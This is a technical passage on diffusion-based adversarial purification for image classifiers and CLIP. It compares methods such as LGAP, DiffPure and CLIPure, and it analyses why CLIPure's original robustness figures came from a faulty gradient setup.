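A captioning model needs the repair to preserve more of an image's detail than a classifier does. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares DiffPure with a newer purifier, DiffCAP, on the task of captioning images attacked at 4/255. DiffCAP's repaired images were closer to the clean originals than DiffPure's, both pixel by pixel and in their content as measured by CLIP.

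### Guiding the repair with a caption

Guidance could let a defender add more noise without losing the image's content. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses the attacked image as the guide, pulling the output towards that image while the diffusion model removes the noise. This works because the attacked image is very close to the clean one. But if the pull is too strong, the repair also restores the perturbation.

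In *Language Guided Adversarial Purification*, Singh and Subramanyam (2023) present LGAP, which generates a caption from the input image and uses it to guide a diffusion model in repairing the image. Both the captioning model and the diffusion model are ready-made. They report that LGAP did better than most existing defenses against strong attacks, without specialized training.

Text-guided diffusion models usually predict the noise twice at each step, once with the caption $c$ and once with an empty caption $\varnothing$, and exaggerate the difference:

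$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

A weight $w$ above 1 makes the caption influence the picture more strongly than it would in an ordinary prediction. If noise has reduced a dog to a brown smudge, the caption "a dog on a lawn" helps the model rebuild a dog rather than a cat.

This repair can fail because the caption comes from the attacked image. A budget of 8/255 keeps the attacked pixels close to the clean ones but doesn't limit how far the caption can change. If the caption now describes tools on a workbench, the repair would draw the smudge as a toolbox.

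Whether the caption is accurate depends on which model the attacker targeted. If the attack was on an image classifier and the captioning model uses a different encoder, the caption for an image of a dog may well still describe a dog. LGAP then adds information that the attack didn't alter. Multi-Shield benefits from CLIP in the same way. If the attack was on the captioning model, or on an encoder that it shares with the classifier, the caption is probably false.

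An attacker who knows about the defense would target both the captioning model and the classifier. These goals don't conflict, because the attacker wants both models to detect the same false object. The repair might even help the attacker by adding real visual evidence of that object to the image.

Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also makes a false caption more harmful. If the noise is light, the dog's outline survives and a false caption can't change much, but some of the perturbation may survive too. Heavy noise removes the perturbation but leaves the caption to determine most of the picture.

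A defender could repair a copy of the image with DiffPure, which uses no text, then caption that copy and use the caption to guide a second repair of the original. The caption could also come from VALD's majority description of several altered copies. Either method would make a false caption less likely under an ordinary attack, but an attacker who knows about these steps could optimize against them too.

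A trusted caption, such as one from a news agency, would avoid the problem, but it makes the repair hard to evaluate. Given enough noise and the text "a dog on a lawn", a diffusion model can draw a dog whatever the input showed. The classifier would then score well because the caption contained the answer, as BLIP2-T5 did when Cui and colleagues put the correct object in its prompt. Evaluators can test for this by giving the purifier clean images with wrong captions and counting how often the classifier's answer matches the caption.

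*Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) points out that researchers have worked out basic recommendations for evaluating unguided purifiers and choosing their settings, but not for guided ones.

### Purifying with DALL-E 2's decoder

Zhang and colleagues tried part of a text-to-image system as a purifier. DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, first produces a CLIP image embedding from the user's text and then draws a picture from that embedding with a second model, the decoder. They used the decoder in two ways. One followed DiffPure, and the other changed the pixels step by step to make the image more probable according to the decoder, an approach known as likelihood maximization. EDM, in the table below, is a diffusion model that works without text. These are results on ImageNet, in percent:

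| Purifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.2 | 44.4 |
| Likelihood maximization with EDM | 69.7 | 18.7 |
| DiffPure with DALL-E 2's decoder | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| Likelihood maximization with DALL-E 2's decoder | 36.9 | 9.2 |

The decoder did badly mainly because it damaged clean images. The classifier got fewer than 40% of them right after the repair, so robust accuracy could not have been high. The decoder also lost a larger share of its accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy was 25–29% of clean accuracy for its two versions, compared with 62% for ordinary DiffPure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decoder's architecture generates slightly worse images than EDM.

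These results are weak evidence about text guidance. The paper labels both decoder versions as using vision and language but doesn't specify which text guided them. If the decoder received the attacked image's own embedding, the guidance would have carried the attacker's false content. The tests also had a serious fault, described below, that may have made the attack on the likelihood version too weak, in which case even 9.2% is too high.

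### CLIPure and its correction

CLIPure, Zhang and colleagues' own method, moves the image's CLIP embedding towards "a photo of a.", the usual class prompt without the class name, and leaves the pixels unchanged. In practice, they averaged 80 such templates. The attacker can't change this text, and it doesn't name any class, so CLIPure avoids the risk of a false caption.

The idea is that the embeddings of clean photographs should be probable given a neutral description of a photograph, and those of attacked ones less probable. Raising an embedding's probability should then undo the attack. Zhang and colleagues support this with a lower bound on what they call purification risk, which measures how far the repair is from an exact reversal of the attack:

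$$\text{risk} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\Delta t\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \log p(x_{\text{adv}})\big\|^2 \;-\; \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The first term is large when the probability changes steeply around attacked images. $\sigma$ and $\Delta t$ describe the noise and duration of the attack. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how much the distributions of attacked and clean images differ. In a test on 512 ImageNet images, the divergence was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels. Zhang and colleagues took this as a reason to repair the embedding.

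That argument has two gaps. First, a low lower bound on the risk doesn't guarantee that the risk is low. Second, the test used images made by attacking undefended CLIP, but an attacker who knows about CLIPure can look for images whose embeddings seem probable and are still wrong.

CLIPure has two versions, which estimate the probability differently. **CLIPure-Cos** uses the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the neutral text. If $u$ is the image embedding and $b$ the neutral text embedding, both scaled to length 1, each step is

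$$u \;\leftarrow\; \frac{u + \eta\, g}{\|u + \eta\, g\|}, \qquad g = b - \cos(u,b)\,u$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the similarity rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. Zhang and colleagues took ten steps with $\eta = 30$. The repair adds 14% to the time CLIP takes to classify an image.

**CLIPure-Diff** uses DALL-E 2's diffusion prior, the part that produces image embeddings from text. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to the image embedding and has the prior predict that noise, given the neutral text. The better the prediction, the more probable the embedding:

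$$\log p(z) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, b) - \epsilon\big\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy embedding. CLIPure-Diff then moves the embedding in the direction that raises this value, again in ten steps. It takes about 28 times as long as plain CLIP, but at 0.01 seconds per image it is still far faster than DiffPure.

In the original results, CLIPure-Cos had 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, each within five points of its clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues have since found that these figures came from a faulty test, as they explain in an appendix to the revised paper. A white-box attacker needs to know how a change in the pixels would alter each step of the repair. But they had left out a software setting, `create_graph=True`, so the software treated the steps' corrections as fixed and gave the attack useless gradients, which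 is an accidental form of gradient obfuscation.

They then tested both versions with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, using 512 images from each dataset, and tested CLIPure-Diff with BPDA as well. The results, in percent, were very different:

| Test | Undefended CLIP | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original white-box test, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Original white-box test, ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 65.0 |
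| Square Attack, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 74.6 |
| Square Attack, average of 13 datasets, 8/255 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 59.9 |
| BPDA, dataset not named | – | – | 0.1 |

The appendix also gives 3.3% for CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10, from a preliminary run. Either way, CLIPure-Cos does no better than CLIP without a defense.

The correction is easy to miss. The revised paper's abstract still gives 91.1% and 72.6%, and the paper keeps the older tables, including one that lists CLIPure-Diff at 94.6% under BPDA on CIFAR-10, though a note above the experiments warns about the faulty setting. The abstract on the website of ICLR, which published *CLIPure* in 2025, also gives the original figures and has no notice of a correction.

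The correction seems to date from after September 2025, since other papers still reported strong results for CLIPure until then. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), an August review, presents CLIPure-Cos as the start of a new kind of purification. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a September paper on another purifier, lists CLIPure at 59.2% under BPDA on CIFAR-10, without naming the version. That test used a smaller CLIP model, but the gap between 59.2% and 0.1% is more likely to come from the attack than from the model. In the same comparison, DiffPure lost less than two points of accuracy under BPDA, which also suggests that the attack was weak.

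When two tests of a defense disagree this much, the lower robustness figure is normally more credible, because the attack behind the higher one may have missed adversarial images that exist.

### Why CLIPure-Cos hardly changes the answer

The appendix explains why such a large step size didn't ruin CLIPure-Cos on clean images. The correction $g$ is always perpendicular to the current embedding:

$$g \cdot u = b \cdot u - \cos(u,b)\,(u \cdot u) = \cos(u,b) - \cos(u,b) = 0$$

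Each step therefore turns the embedding, and a step size of 30 turns it by almost 90 degrees. The embedding overshoots the neutral text, and the next step turns it back.

Suppose the image embedding and the neutral text are 60 degrees apart. The length of $g$ is then $\sin 60° \approx 0.87$, so the first step adds a perpendicular push of $30 \times 0.87 \approx 26$ to an embedding of length 1. After rescaling, the embedding has turned by

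$$\arctan(26) \approx 87.8°$$

This takes it 27.8 degrees past the neutral text. In the second step, the push is $30 \times \sin 27.8° \approx 14$, in the opposite direction, and turns the embedding back by

$$\arctan(14) \approx 85.9°$$

The embedding is now only 1.9 degrees from where it started. The remaining eight steps repeat this back-and-forth movement. Each pair of steps leaves the embedding slightly short of where that pair began, so it ends up about 7 degrees from its original starting point.

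CLIP's image and text embeddings are usually further apart than in this example. With a cosine similarity of 0.2, the angle between them is about 78 degrees, and by the same calculation the embedding moves 9 degrees from its start after two steps and 20 degrees after ten. Even this larger movement may not change CLIP's answer, because it is all towards the neutral text, which is about equally close to every class.

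The two-number embeddings used earlier show why this doesn't help. The attacked dog photo was at (4, 3), "a photo of a dog" at (5, 12) and "a photo of a cat" at (12, 5). A neutral text halfway between the two classes would point along (1, 1). Moving the photo towards it by any amount $k$ gives $(4+k,\; 3+k)$. Both class texts have the same length, so it is enough to compare the sums of products:

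$$\text{dog: } 5(4+k) + 12(3+k) = 56 + 17k$$

$$\text{cat: } 12(4+k) + 5(3+k) = 63 + 17k$$

"Cat" stays ahead by 7 however far the photo moves.

The same is true of real embeddings, apart from one small effect. Every step of CLIPure-Cos mixes the current embedding with the neutral text, so the final embedding is always $\alpha u + \beta b$ for some numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $u$ is the original embedding. CLIP ranks the classes by

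$$\alpha\,(u \cdot t_k) + \beta\,(b \cdot t_k)$$

where $t_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$, scaled to length 1. The first part keeps CLIP's original ranking, including the attacker's wrong answer at the top. The second part slightly favours classes whose names are close to the neutral text, whatever the picture shows. It may correct an occasional close call, but it contains no evidence about whether the photo shows a dog. A smaller step size wouldn't fix this, so CLIPure-Cos had little chance of working even if the test had been sound.

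The ranking is preserved only because $\alpha$ is positive after an even number of steps. After one step in the 60-degree example, the embedding before rescaling is $-14u + 30b$. The minus sign reverses the original ranking, so CLIP would tend to choose the class that matched the image worst. Using ten steps instead of nine apparently kept clean accuracy high.

### Clues in the original results

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they misread one clue. On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff's robust accuracy rose slightly when the attack budget doubled, from 65.9% at 2/255 to 66.3% at 4/255. They had attributed this to randomness in the diffusion prior. The clue was weak, because with 1,000 images a difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance.

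CLIPure-Cos averaged 68.8% over the 13 datasets at 2/255 and 67.4% at 4/255, so doubling the budget lowered its score by less than two points. FARE, the fine-tuned version of CLIP, fell from 45.9% to 32.4% in the same tests. CLIPure-Cos's small drop is close to one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list.

When Zhang and colleagues left out the rescaling of the embeddings, they struggled to get robust accuracy on ImageNet above 10%, even after trying many settings. This is odd because the repair is based on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. They took the result as evidence that rescaling was essential to the defense. In hindsight, the versions without it may have scored lower only because they left the attack with usable gradients.

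Square Attack would have exposed the problem, as noted in the appendix. Running a few hundred images that fool undefended CLIP through the repair would also have been enough, and this test is simpler because it needs no new attack. CLIPure-Cos leaves CLIP's ranking almost unchanged, so most of those images should fool it too.

### What CLIPure-Diff can still do

The algebra that rules out CLIPure-Cos doesn't apply to CLIPure-Diff. The diffusion prior has learned what image embeddings look like, so its correction can depend on the whole embedding and move it in directions that favour one class over another. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an attack made CLIP classify an airplane as a truck, and CLIPure-Diff moved the embedding back to "airplane".

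The defense scored 59.9% under Square Attack, compared with 3.6% for undefended CLIP, and clean accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 71.1%. Results varied widely between datasets, from 95.5% on STL-10 to 20.9% on aircraft models. On PCAM, which has only two classes, it scored 28.9%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of the improvement may come from randomness instead of repair. CLIPure-Diff draws new noise at every step, so the same image can get a different score each time, which makes it harder for Square Attack to identify useful changes. Averaging several runs before each decision would be a stronger but slower test.

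The comparison with adversarially fine-tuned models is also unreliable. The appendix reports that CLIPure-Diff was over 15 times as robust as the best of them under Square Attack. But the clean accuracies listed for both fine-tuned models, FARE and TeCoA, match those of CLIPure-Cos to two decimal places on all 13 datasets. These accuracies average 73.45%, whereas in the paper's earlier tests FARE averaged 61.1% on clean images and TeCoA 54.2%. The researchers probably ran ordinary CLIP instead of the fine-tuned models by mistake.

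BPDA is the most important test against an informed attacker, and it left CLIPure-Diff with 0.1% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't say which smooth substitute they used for the repair, but for another defense they describe one that treats the repair as if it changed nothing. If they used it here too, the gradient of undefended CLIP was enough to guide an attack past the diffusion prior.

The appendix's summary nevertheless calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust" because it resists black-box attacks. This protection is narrow because CLIPure-Diff uses the ordinary CLIP model and a ready-made diffusion prior. An attacker who can get both can build a copy of the defense, run BPDA on the copy and upload the finished image, without needing access to the defender's system.
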